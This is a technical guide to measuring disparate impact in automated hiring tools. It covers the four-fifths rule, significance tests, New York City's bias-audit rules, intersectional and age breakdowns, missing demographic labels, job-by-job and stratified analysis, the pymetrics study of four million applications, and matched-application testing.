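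The pool of 32 has the lowest ratio but provides the weakest evidence. If every applicant had the same chance of advancing, the women's ratio would fall below 0.8 in about 27 percent of pools this size. If one more woman and one fewer man had advanced, this pool's ratio would have been 0.93. The EEOC recommends a similar check. In its example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate, so the agencies would not assume a disparity without other evidence.

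A low z does not show that the tool is unbiased either. With 32 applicants, the data are compatible with anything from an 18-point advantage for women to a 51-point advantage for men. At the same selection rates, z would reach 1.96 with about 90 men and 55 women, so it makes sense to collect more decisions. The EEOC (2024) regulation containing the four-fifths rule allows an employer to use evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere. A vendor that reports "no significant disparity" without giving the number of applicants may have tested too few to detect one.

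*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, illustrates the problem of small samples. In one hiring test, an agent selected 50 percent of applications with names typical of white men and 64.6 percent of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.774. The researchers treated this as a screening result because it came from only 24 invented profiles and was the only one of the 34 ratios they calculated that fell below 0.8. They point out that the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error, which makes it easy to use but also easy to trigger with so few profiles. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed in 1979 that the rule can lead to large errors, both finding disparities where none exist and missing real ones.

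In the pool of 100,000, by contrast, chance is not a credible explanation for the difference, but the difference is only two percentage points. Raghavan and Kim note that with enough data, a significance test is likely to pick up small, idiosyncratic differences that may not warrant legal action. The remaining question is practical significance, meaning whether the difference is big enough to matter. A shortfall of 1,000 women is not trivial, although each woman's chance was only slightly lower than a man's.

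Comparing rejection rates is another way to judge practical significance. The EEOC describes a rule against hiring people with arrest records that disqualifies 10 percent of Hispanic applicants and 4 percent of white applicants. Their pass rates are 90 and 96 percent, a ratio of 0.94, which is well above the four-fifths threshold, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies would count that as adverse impact. In the pool of 100,000, women are only 1.04 times as likely as men to be rejected, so the case for concern is much weaker.

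### How the cut-off changes the result

The next table extends the earlier invented example of 500 men and 500 women to five possible cut-offs. The applicants' scores are the same in every row.

| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 (80%) | 380 (76%) | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 300 (60%) | 270 (54%) | 0.90 | 1.9 |
| 70 | 200 (40%) | 150 (30%) | 0.75 | 3.3 |
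| 80 | 100 (20%) | 60 (12%) | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| 90 | 30 (6%) | 12 (2.4%) | 0.40 | 2.8 |

The ratio falls steadily as the cut-off rises because women are scarcest among the highest scorers. The ratio is lowest at a cut-off of 90, but z drops there because only 42 people pass. An employer that chose a cut-off of 60 could report that the tool passed both tests, but at 70 the tool would fail both.

The same gap in hiring rates also produces a lower ratio when an employer is more selective. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2 percent of white and 1.5 percent of Black applicants with one that hires 90 and 73 percent. The first fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75, though its gap is only half a percentage point. The second passes at 0.81 with a gap of 17 points, which affects far more Black applicants.

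Some employers don't select applicants by a fixed cut-off. A recruiter may call people in order of score until enough interviews are booked, or may weigh the score against other information. Raghavan and Kim warn that an employer could set a cut-off that the groups pass at equal rates while the ranking above it still strongly favors one of them. If recruiters then work down the list from the top, the disparity reappears later in the process. For a ranked list, the assessor can count as "advanced" only the people whose applications the recruiter opened, or the top 50 if that is how far recruiters usually get. Yashwant and colleagues likewise test who remains among the top-ranked applicants, because a job-matching system produces an ordered shortlist rather than separate yes-or-no decisions.

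The same problem affects research on live tools. Bommasani and colleagues treated every pymetrics score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as the vendor did when it published results. Some of the vendor's clients divided the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend," and others used five tiers. An employer that interviewed only the top tier could have had a very different impact ratio from the study's.

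### New York City's scoring rate

New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, including tools that produce a score without a fixed cut-off. For those tools, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's scoring rate as the share of its members who scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

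*scoring rate = number in the group scoring above the overall median ÷ number in the group*

Suppose the median score among the 1,000 applicants in the table is 63, and 268 men and 232 women score above it. The scoring rates are 53.6 percent for men and 46.4 percent for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.87.

The city's method treats the median score as the cut-off, so about half the applicants pass. That allows auditors to compare tools with different scales and stops employers from choosing a flattering threshold. But auditors learn little from it about an employer that interviews only the top tenth. The insurer could publish a ratio of 0.87 while using a cut-off of 80, at which the ratio is 0.60. Tied scores are another problem, because applicants who score exactly at the median do not count as above it. If a language model gives a third of applicants 7 out of 10 and 7 is the median,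 that entire third fails.

The rule lets auditors use test data if an employer has too few past decisions for a "statistically significant bias audit." *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules do not specify how an auditor should assess significance. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same records are sufficient.

### Combining sex and race

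A tool can pass separate disparate impact tests for sex and race while disadvantaging people with a particular combination of the two. The next example uses another invented applicant pool.

| | White | Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 of 400 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| Women | 200 of 400 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 270 of 600 (45%) |
| Both | 400 of 800 (50%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 570 of 1,200 (47.5%) |

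The impact ratio is 0.90 for women and 0.85 for Black applicants. Black women advance at a rate of 35 percent, compared with 50 percent for each of the other three groups, so their ratio is 0.70. The difference between their rate and that of white men has a z-score of 3.5. The tool disadvantages only Black women, but the separate comparisons by sex and by race average their results with those of white women and Black men.

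The EEOC's guidance does not require employers to compare groups defined by both race and sex. The agency reasons that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by sex or by race is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. The table shows that such a procedure can still have an adverse impact on a subgroup, and New York City requires figures for the combined groups.

The city's own example shows why those figures are useful but hard to interpret. A tool assesses 2,571 applicants, and the ratios are at least 0.97 by sex and at least 0.84 by race. Among the 14 groups that combine sex and race, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom 7 of 17 advanced. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90, so this is weak evidence of a disparity.

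An auditor could also have left that ratio out. The rule lets auditors omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and those 17 women make up 0.7 percent. The auditor must still publish the group's size and selection rate and justify the omission. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that the exclusion can remove the groups most exposed to bias. The objection is fair, but a ratio based on 17 people would not protect them much, and combining several years of decisions would help more.

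Small groups can also distort every other group's ratio, because one of them may set the highest rate. In the city's second example, a tool scores 168 people for "culture fit." The highest scoring rate is 75 percent, shared by the 16 Hispanic men and the 4 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Measured against that rate, 10 of the 14 combined groups fall below 0.8. With so many comparisons, some will fail by chance, so assessors adjust their significance tests when they run many at once.

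### Calculating age separately

Age needs its own calculation because the usual rules leave it out. The EEOC regulation excludes employers' duties under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act from the Guidelines. New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) takes its categories from the federal EEO-1 report, which covered sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can meet the city's requirements without examining age. An assessor can still calculate an impact ratio by age, but the 0.8 threshold comes from the Guidelines, which do not cover age discrimination.

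The Act protects people who are 40 or older, so the basic comparison is between them and applicants under 40. Age should be the applicant's age on the date of the decision. This invented pool shows what the comparison can miss.

| Age | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Ratio to under-40s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 600 | 300 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 40–49 | 250 | 125 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 50–59 | 100 | 38 | 38% | 0.76 |
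| 60 and over | 50 | 14 | 28% | 0.56 |
| All 40 and over | 400 | 177 | 44% | 0.89 |

For all applicants aged 40 and over, the ratio is 0.89 and z is 1.8, so the tool passes both tests. For applicants aged 50 and over, the ratio is 0.69 and z is 3.4. Including the 250 applicants in their forties, who advance as often as younger people, hides most of this disparity.

Treating all applicants under 40 as one group can also hide a disparity. A model that favors ten to twenty years of experience may give low scores to both recent graduates and people in their sixties. The graduates' low scores reduce the under-40 selection rate, bringing it closer to the rate for older applicants. Splitting the younger applicants into bands, such as under 30 and 30 to 39, would reveal this.

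Assessors should choose the age bands before looking at the results, since someone who tries every possible boundary will eventually find a disparity. Courts disagree about the legal weight of narrower bands. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), a federal appeals court allowed workers aged 50 and over to base a disparate impact claim on their own group's results, while some other appeals courts had rejected such claims. Narrower bands are useful for finding out what a tool does, whichever view prevails.

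### Where the group labels come from

All these calculations require knowing each applicant's group. The most direct method is to ask applicants, and their answers are usually the best evidence of how they identify, but many skip the question and some employers never let the vendor ask it. In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found that 52 percent of applicants had no recorded sex and 60 percent had no recorded race. The form offered US racial categories to applicants around the world, who may not have found one that described them.

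An assessor can instead estimate race from names and addresses. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines data on the racial makeup of the applicant's neighborhood and of people with the applicant's surname. It produces probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that an applicant is Black. Because many Black and white Americans share surnames, the estimate depends heavily on the address, and the method is likely to mislabel a Black applicant who lives in a mostly white suburb. Changing surname on marriage can also cause errors. First names often indicate sex fairly well, but they work poorly when both sexes use the name or when it is rare in the software's data.

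Even random labeling errors tend to make a disparity look smaller. Suppose 400 of 800 white applicants and 70 of 200 Black applicants advance, for a true ratio of 0.70. The software labels 60 of the Black applicants as white and 60 of the white applicants as Black, and both mislabeled sets advance at the true rates of their groups. The apparent rates are then 48.9 percent for white applicants and 39.5 percent for Black applicants. The labeling errors alone have raised the ratio to 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold.

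Real errors in estimating race are unlikely to be random. A scoring model that uses college names or past employers may treat a Black applicant from a white suburb differently from one who lives in a mostly Black neighborhood. The race estimate is also most often wrong for Black applicants from white suburbs, so the measured ratio could be too high or too low. An employer that has self-reported race for some applicants can run the estimation software on them and measure its errors directly.

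For age, the assessor can use a date of birth if the employer has one, or estimate it from the résumé. Adding 22 to the number of years since a first degree works only for people who graduated at about 22. Someone who finished a degree at 35 in 2015 would appear to be 33 in 2026 but would be 46, which is above the legal age threshold. Older applicants may also remove graduation dates or early jobs to hide their age, so the people with no usable dates may be disproportionately old.

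### How missing labels change the ratio

Missing labels barely distort the ratio if the people who answer advance at the same rate as the rest of their group, but they still reduce the sample. Bommasani and colleagues analyzed only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They expect their totals to understate adverse impact because they could not count the other positions or the applicants who gave no answer.

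The impact ratio changes when selected and rejected applicants answer demographic questions at different rates. For example, if the employer asks for applicants' sex in a survey sent after the screening, those who were rejected may be less willing to fill it in.

| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 200 of 400 advanced (50%) | 152 of 400 advanced (38%) | 0.76 |
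| Those who answered | 120 of 240 advanced (50%) | 114 of 238 advanced (48%) | 0.96 |

In this example, 60 percent of men answer, whether they advanced or were rejected. Women answer at a rate of 75 percent if they advanced and 50 percent if they were rejected. The assessor sees the second row and finds almost no disparity. A different pattern of answers could also make a disparity appear where none exists.

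Of the 478 applicants who reported their sex, 49 percent advanced, compared with 37 percent of the 322 who did not. An assessor can compare these rates without knowing the sex of the nonrespondents, and the gap shows that the respondents are not typical. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) gives similar examples, in which another figure the audit had already produced pointed in the opposite direction from the published rate. It proposes nine items for every audit report and notes that institutions already hold the data for them.

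New York City's rule requires the published summary to state how many people have an unknown sex or race (250 in the rule's first example), but not how many of them advanced. Asking the demographic question at the start of the application, before anyone knows the result, would remove the most obvious cause of the problem.

### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

Impact ratios compare how often groups advance, regardless of whether the tool picks the right people. Another family of measures compares its mistakes. *Equal opportunity* requires that qualified applicants from each group have the same chance of advancing, and *equalized odds* requires this of unqualified applicants as well. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* measures the first with:

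*equal opportunity difference = true positive rate of the disadvantaged group − true positive rate of the privileged group*

The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants who advance. A difference of zero between two groups means that qualified applicants in both groups advance at the same rate.

The next invented tool advances men and women at exactly the same rate.

| | Men | Women |
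|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Advanced | 80 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| Qualified and advanced | 70 | 50 |
| Unqualified and advanced | 10 | 30 |

The impact ratio is 1.00, but a qualified man has a 70 percent chance of advancing and a qualified woman has a 50 percent chance, so the equal opportunity difference is −20 percentage points. The tool is much worse at identifying qualified women than qualified men, and it advances unqualified women in their place. Raghavan and Kim warn that a vendor that builds a model to meet a target ratio may produce a similar result, because the ratio does not measure accuracy.

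A tool can also have equal error rates but unequal selection rates. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women are qualified, and the tool advances 80 percent of qualified and 10 percent of unqualified applicants of either sex. Its error rates are the same for both sexes, but 90 men and 62 women advance, for an impact ratio of 0.69. When the share of qualified people differs between groups, tuning the tool generally cannot equalize both error rates and selection rates. Under US disparate impact law, the analysis starts with selection rates, and qualifications are considered as part of the employer's defense. Error rates are more useful for checking whether a tool works equally well for everyone.

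Error rates also require data that hiring records usually lack. An impact ratio needs only the decision and the applicant's group, but an error rate also needs a true label for whether each person was qualified. Rejected applicants, including the qualified women the tool turned away, have no job record that could supply this label. A vendor may have labels for everyone in its training or test data, so it can calculate error rates on that data before anyone uses the tool. For live applicants, the employer could interview or hire a random sample of people below the cut-off, or ask trained reviewers to judge applications without seeing the scores. As with training labels, biased ratings would distort the result, because if reviewers underrated a qualified woman, the tool's rejection of her would count as correct.

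## Why results must be examined job by job

Employers select people for particular jobs, but vendors and auditors often combine the records of many jobs before calculating an impact ratio. This can completely hide a disparity. Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs, each with 500 applicants from group X and 500 from group Y.

| | Group X advanced | Group Y advanced | Lower group's impact ratio |
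|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 300 of 500 (60%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Job B | 210 of 500 (42%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 1.00 |

The difference between the groups has a z-score of 5.7 in each job, so chance is not a credible explanation, but the difference disappears when the figures for the two jobs are combined. A member of group Y who wanted job A gains nothing from the tool's bias toward group Y in job B.

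Merging results across jobs can also produce a disparity that exists in neither job, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose the tool advances 60 percent of each group for job A and 20 percent of each group for job B. If 800 members of group X apply for job A and 200 for job B, while 200 members of group Y apply for job A and 800 for job B, then 520 members of X advance and only 280 members of Y. The merged ratio is 0.54, even though both groups advance at the same rate in each job, because it also reflects which jobs people applied for.

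### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues measured how much merging matters in practice, using records that pymetrics, a vendor of game-based assessments, gave them for December 2018 to December 2022. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. About half of the employers had annual revenue above $5 billion. Each position drew an average of 2,404 applications. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential company information, but it could not veto or edit their findings.

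The researchers first tested all the positions together, then each one separately. The last two columns show how many positions failed both the four-fifths rule and the z-test, before and after correcting for the number of tests.

| Group | Merged selection rate | Positions tested | Disparate impact, uncorrected | Disparate impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
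| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The merged rates pass the four-fifths rule, since the lowest, for Black applicants, is 90 percent of the white rate. But when positions were tested individually, about one in ten had a disparate impact on Black applicants and one in nineteen on Asian applicants.

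The affected positions were unusually popular. Black applicants sent them 39,986 applications, 25.9 percent of their total, and 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one. Asian applicants sent them 115,317 applications, 14.7 percent of their total, and 18.5 percent of Asian applicants applied to at least one. If pymetrics had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have advanced.

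Sample size partly explains this concentration. The positions with a disparate impact on Black applicants drew about 490 applications each from Black applicants, while the other tested positions averaged at most about 170. Some other positions may have had equally large gaps but too few applicants for the test to confirm them.

Grouping the positions by occupation did not reveal most of the problem. In computer and mathematical jobs, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which passes, but 8 of the 48 tested positions had a disparate impact after correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group whose overall ratios failed, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and it had at most ten tested positions for each.

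Disparities by sex were much rarer. Seventeen positions, fewer than 2 percent of those tested, had a disparate impact on women, and one had a disparate impact on men. When the researchers combined sex and race, 44 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with a disparate impact on Black women. That figure is not directly comparable with the 25.9 percent for all Black applicants, because the highest selection rate in a position tends to be higher when more groups are compared.

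### The 30-applicant minimum

The percentages in the table are shares of the positions tested, and many positions could not be tested. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the 10.6 percent as a share of the jobs in the data set, but the test for Black applicants left out 974 of the 1,746 positions.

The minimum of 30 applicants with a known race excludes the smallest pools, but it counts applicants of every race, so a position can qualify with very few members of the group being assessed. If a position has 36 white and 2 Black applicants, and the model recommends 21 of the white applicants and neither of the Black ones, the impact ratio is zero. But z is only 1.6, so the position is recorded as having no disparate impact. Such positions lower the percentage of positions with disparate impact without providing evidence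 that the tool treated applicants equally.

### Correcting for many tests

Testing hundreds of positions produces false alarms. If the tool had no disparity anywhere, the z-test alone would flag about 2.5 percent of positions for a given group, or about 19 of the 772 tested for Black applicants. The actual number of false alarms would be somewhat higher, because each group is compared with whichever group happened to do best.

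Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5 percent. The correction uses each position's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

1. Rank the *m* positions from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Compare the *k*th p-value with 0.05 × *k* ÷ *m*.
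3. Find the largest *k* whose p-value is no higher than its limit.
4. Flag that position and every position ranked above it.

Suppose an auditor tests ten positions and the six smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.034 and 0.048. Without a correction, the auditor would flag all six positions because their p-values are below 0.05. The corrected limits for those ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030. The first three p-values are within their limits and the next three are not. If the remaining four also exceed their limits, the auditor flags three positions.

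The correction reduced the number of positions with a disparate impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. About four of those 82 should be false alarms. For Hispanic applicants, the number dropped from 46 to 6, so most of the 46 apparent disparities could easily have been due to chance.

Whether to use the corrected or uncorrected result depends on how someone came to examine the position. A vendor that scans its whole client list needs to correct for multiple tests, or it will spend much of its time on disparities that arose by chance. An applicant who challenges a rejection from one job has run only one test, so no correction is needed. Bommasani and colleagues observe that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC could choose to investigate employers whose positions show a disparity. A position whose disparity is not significant after correction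 may still deserve another look once more people have applied.

### Why the vendor's own analysis looked better

pymetrics's researchers had earlier published results that gave no cause for scrutiny. They studied 60 models built for 26 employers in 2019 and 2020, which had screened about 400,000 people. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black applicants compared with white applicants, 0.97 for Hispanic applicants and 0.98 for women compared with men. They did not give a ratio for Asian applicants.

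Individual models can fail even when the average ratio is 0.93. The ratios for Black applicants had a standard deviation of 0.10, so if they followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have been below 0.8. The vendor's average and the later study's worst cases may therefore reflect much the same pattern.

In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, the study's coauthor Sarah Bana said the averaging was the main reason for the different conclusions. She added that the earlier work covered far fewer positions, some of them overseas and so possibly outside US employment law.

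Bana also compared the pattern to a model that favors one group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary of the study, uses the same example. The example shows how averages can mislead, but the published counts suggest that opposite disparities were not the main reason the merged results passed. After correction, only 4 of 877 positions had a disparate impact on white applicants. More likely, several hundred positions with modest gaps diluted the 82 with large ones. An auditor who looked only for disparities in opposite directions would miss this effect.

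### Gaps in the records

Race was not recorded for about 60 percent of applicants, so the totals are probably too low, as Bommasani and colleagues expect. The ratio for any one position could be too high or too low.

Many of the applicants were outside the United States. Only 16 percent listed the US as their country, more than half listed no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule may have no legal force for many of these positions. Where a position attracted people from several countries, a gap between racial groups could partly reflect differences between countries.

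The study does not show why the disparities arose. Bana told Smith that the games may pick up behavior that acts as a proxy for race, but called this a guess. Bana also said that the employees used to train the models were probably not very diverse, though the researchers could not observe this. One game measures risk tolerance by having players inflate balloons that may pop, and a friend had pointed out to Bana that risk aversion looks very different in someone living in poverty. This is a plausible explanation for the results, but nobody has tested it.

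The researchers also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. The finding of disparate impact doesn't depend on such measures, but without them the study cannot establish whether the employers had a good defense or whether pymetrics could have offered a less discriminatory alternative.

The records also end with the recommendation, so they do not show whom the employers hired. Bommasani and colleagues think employers very likely rejected applicants whom pymetrics did not recommend, because recruiters could hardly read 2,404 applications for one position. Recruiters may still have widened or narrowed the gap among the applicants they considered.

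These results cover only one vendor's games and end in the year that vendor changed owners, so they cannot be used to estimate a disparity rate for today's language-model screeners. Lichtenberg reports that the current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

### When one vendor rejects the same people repeatedly

Each applicant had an identification number, so Bommasani and colleagues could also follow people from one employer to another. They looked for *systemic rejection*, where pymetrics did not recommend a person for any of the positions they had applied to.

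Some people will be unlucky everywhere even if every decision is independent, so the researchers needed a baseline. For a person who applies to *k* positions with selection rates s₁ to s*ₖ*, it is:

*chance of no recommendation = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)*

If pymetrics recommends 70, 60 and 50 percent of applicants for three positions, and the decisions are independent, someone who applies for all three has a 6 percent chance (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5) of being recommended for none. The researchers averaged these chances over everyone who had made the same number of applications and compared the average with the share of those people whom pymetrics had recommended for none.

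For every number of applications, the share of people rejected everywhere was higher than independent decisions would produce. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation. At the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, independent decisions would produce about 3 percent. Among people with ten applications, the actual share was 4 percent, compared with less than 0.02 percent on the same rough calculation. The result for four applications is much firmer evidence because it involves more than 3,500 people who were rejected everywhere. The ten-application figure, which has attracted the most attention, rests on only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected everywhere.

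Repeated rejection is unsurprising given how pymetrics worked. A person's stored game results counted again in each new application, and 12 of the games were the same for every position. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, so an applicant to both would receive an identical score. Few people applied to both, though, and most of the repeated rejection came from different models that gave similar weight to the same results.

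A comparison with another data set is weaker evidence that the shared vendor is to blame. Bommasani and colleagues applied their method to an experiment in which other researchers had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The outcomes were close to what they would be if each company's decision were independent. Among invented applicants with two applications, for instance, 58.2 percent received no callback, and independence predicted 57.7 percent. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Separate vendors that each measured ability well would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. Without a measure of applicant quality, Bommasani and colleagues cannot distinguish such agreement from errors that pymetrics's models shared.

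The researchers then tested whether people rejected for one job could be recommended for another. pymetrics ran a random sample of past applicants through 495 of its models, which produced usable results for 939 people. Each received a recommendation from at least 52 models.

Nobody applies to 495 jobs, though, and many of those jobs would be in the wrong country or line of work. A more realistic simulation limited each person to models that shared an applicant with a model that had already assessed that person. On average, this made 145 models available to each person, up from 1.23. The researchers drew applications at random from that set. Each person had to submit 25 applications before fewer than one person in a thousand received no recommendation, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. A recommendation only put the applicant in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview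 would take more applications.

Impact ratios cannot detect this harm, even when an auditor calculates them separately for every job. Suppose two employers screen the same 100 men and 100 women, and each advances 50 men and 50 women. If they advance the same people, both employers reject the same 50 men and 50 women. If their decisions are independent, both reject only about 25 men and 25 women. Every impact ratio is 1.00 in either case. Telling the two cases apart requires linking each person's results across employers, which usually only the vendor can do.

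In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), philosopher Brian Hedden and computer scientist Manish Raghavan dispute that a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. They point out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people will go without a job whichever algorithms employers use. If every firm ranks candidates identically and hires in turn, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. But when firms use different algorithms, a candidate whom every firm ranks second can end up without a job. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that passing a screen is worth much to someone who is not hired.

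This is a good reply to anyone who reads the pymetrics results as a measure of unemployment. The study counted recommendations, and more recommendations would not have created more jobs. It is a weaker reply to concerns about how rejections are distributed among applicants. The same number of people could be out of work at any moment whether many applicants wait a few weeks or a few wait for years, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research on the harm that long unemployment does to health and future job prospects. It is unknown whether a shared vendor lengthens anyone's search, because the pymetrics data do not include jobs obtained elsewhere.

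Hedden and Raghavan also see an advantage in a shared algorithm, because discrimination may be easier to find and fix when outcomes can be traced to one ranking. The pymetrics study is an example, but it was possible only because the vendor chose to share its data.

### Merged data in New York City's audits

New York City's bias audit rules allow the kind of merging that hid the disparities at pymetrics. In an example in the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, an employer wants to screen résumés for one job posting, and the vendor gives the auditor records from several employers. The results for the 2,571 applicants are broken down by sex and race, but not by job or employer.

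Under the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-302 Data Requirements*, an employer may rely on a multi-employer audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. In one example, an employer may choose the multi-employer audit even though its three years of records are enough for a statistically significant audit of its own. If that employer hired only for job A in the table at the start of this section, and another client hired only for job B, the employer could publish a ratio of 1.00 even though the ratio in its own hiring was 0.70.

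The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms in its *AEDT FAQ* that audits may combine data from different employers and that the law does not specify which historical data they must use. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* reports that the mix of groups in some published audits suggests the data came from outside New York. It recommends limiting audits to the previous 12 months and to hiring relevant to the city. Those limits would make audits easier to compare but would not separate the results by job.

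Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure disparate impact for each position, and note that this may conflict with the city's guidance. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because the rule sets out what an audit must contain "at a minimum." An auditor can add results for each job, and a buyer can ask for them.

Merging results can also mislead within a single organization. *Applied and Filtered* argues that a New York-style audit would have cleared Barcelona's employment agency and missed its gaps in shortlisting for mid-salary and full-time jobs. It traces those gaps to a combination of the vacancies on offer, the keywords staff chose, the software's filters, and the decisions of staff and employers. Breaking results down by job can therefore show where a disparity occurs, but not necessarily what caused it.

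### Combining small jobs without merging them

Many jobs have too little data to test separately. A chain that hires six people at each of 200 branches could disadvantage women at every branch without a statistically significant result at any of them. New York City's rules give an example of a similar problem, in which an employment agency has six months of records, too few for an audit. The agency may rely on data from other employers as long as it also supplies its own.

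The Mantel-Haenszel test uses all the records without comparing applicants for one job with applicants for another. It is a stratified test, which compares applicants within each job (or *stratum*) and then adds up the results. In this invented example, an employer uses the same tool for two warehouse sites and two teams of analysts.

| Job | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women expected | Women's shortfall |
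|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, site 1 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 54.4 | 2.4 |
| Warehouse, site 2 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 50.4 | 2.4 |
| Analysts, team 1 | 32 of 80 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| Analysts, team 2 | 28 of 80 (35%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| All jobs merged | 91 of 200 (45.5%) | 109 of 200 (54.5%) | | |

Women advance at a lower rate than men in every job, but z is about 1.3 or less in each, so the difference isn't statistically significant in any single job. Merging the data from all the jobs hides the difference and makes women seem to do better than men, because most of the women applied for warehouse jobs, where most applicants advance.

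The fourth column gives the number of women who would advance, on average, if the tool chose the same number of people at random from that job's applicants. At site 1, 68 of 100 applicants advanced and 80 of the applicants were women, so the expected number is 80 × 68 ÷ 100 = 54.4. The test adds the shortfalls and divides by the variation that chance would produce:

*z = sum of shortfalls ÷ √(sum of V)*

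*V = women × men × advanced × rejected ÷ [N² × (N − 1)]*

Each job has its own V, calculated from its numbers of women, men, people advanced and people rejected, and N is the job's total number of applicants. Here the shortfalls add up to 9.6 and the values of V to 14.6, so z is 2.5. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the combined shortfall, although no single job's results could have shown this.

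A related formula gives one impact ratio for all the jobs:

*combined ratio = sum of (women advanced × men ÷ N) ÷ sum of (men advanced × women ÷ N)*

The result is 0.74. The merged records had put women ahead, while the stratified ratio is below the four-fifths threshold.

Stratified tests can also miss disparities that run in opposite directions in different jobs. In the two-job example at the start of this section, group Y has a shortfall of 45 people in job A and a surplus of 45 in job B, so the total is zero and the test detects no disparity. An assessor therefore needs to check whether the disparities run in the same direction before combining the jobs. The Breslow-Day test does this formally by testing whether the odds of advancing differ between the groups by the same factor in every job, but it too has little power when each job has few applicants.

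It makes sense to combine jobs that use the same model, cut-off and set of questions, because a disparity in one is likely to have the same source as a disparity in another. Combining jobs from a vendor's entire client list would dilute the results as the pymetrics averages did, hiding a few jobs with large gaps among hundreds with small ones. An employer should test a job separately if it has enough applicants, and use the stratified test for jobs with too few.

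## Stress tests with matched applications

An impact ratio compares selection rates between groups made up of different people. If women pass a screen at a lower rate than men, the tool may be responding to their sex, or the women who applied may have had less of the experience it scores highly. A matched-application test rules out the second explanation by submitting the same application more than once and changing only the cues to sex, race or age. Any consistent difference in the results must come from those cues.

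Economists developed the method to test employers. In an experiment in Boston and Chicago, published in 2004, invented résumés with typically White names drew 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names (recounted in Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). Software is much easier to test this way because it can process thousands of matched pairs in a day.

### Building the test

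1. Choose real job postings of the kind the product screens.
2. Write base applications for them, including strong, borderline and unqualified candidates.
3. Copy each application, changing only the cue, such as the name.
4. Submit every copy through the complete product, with the employer's own questions, settings and cut-off.
5. Submit some copies again with nothing changed.
6. Compare the decisions within each pair.

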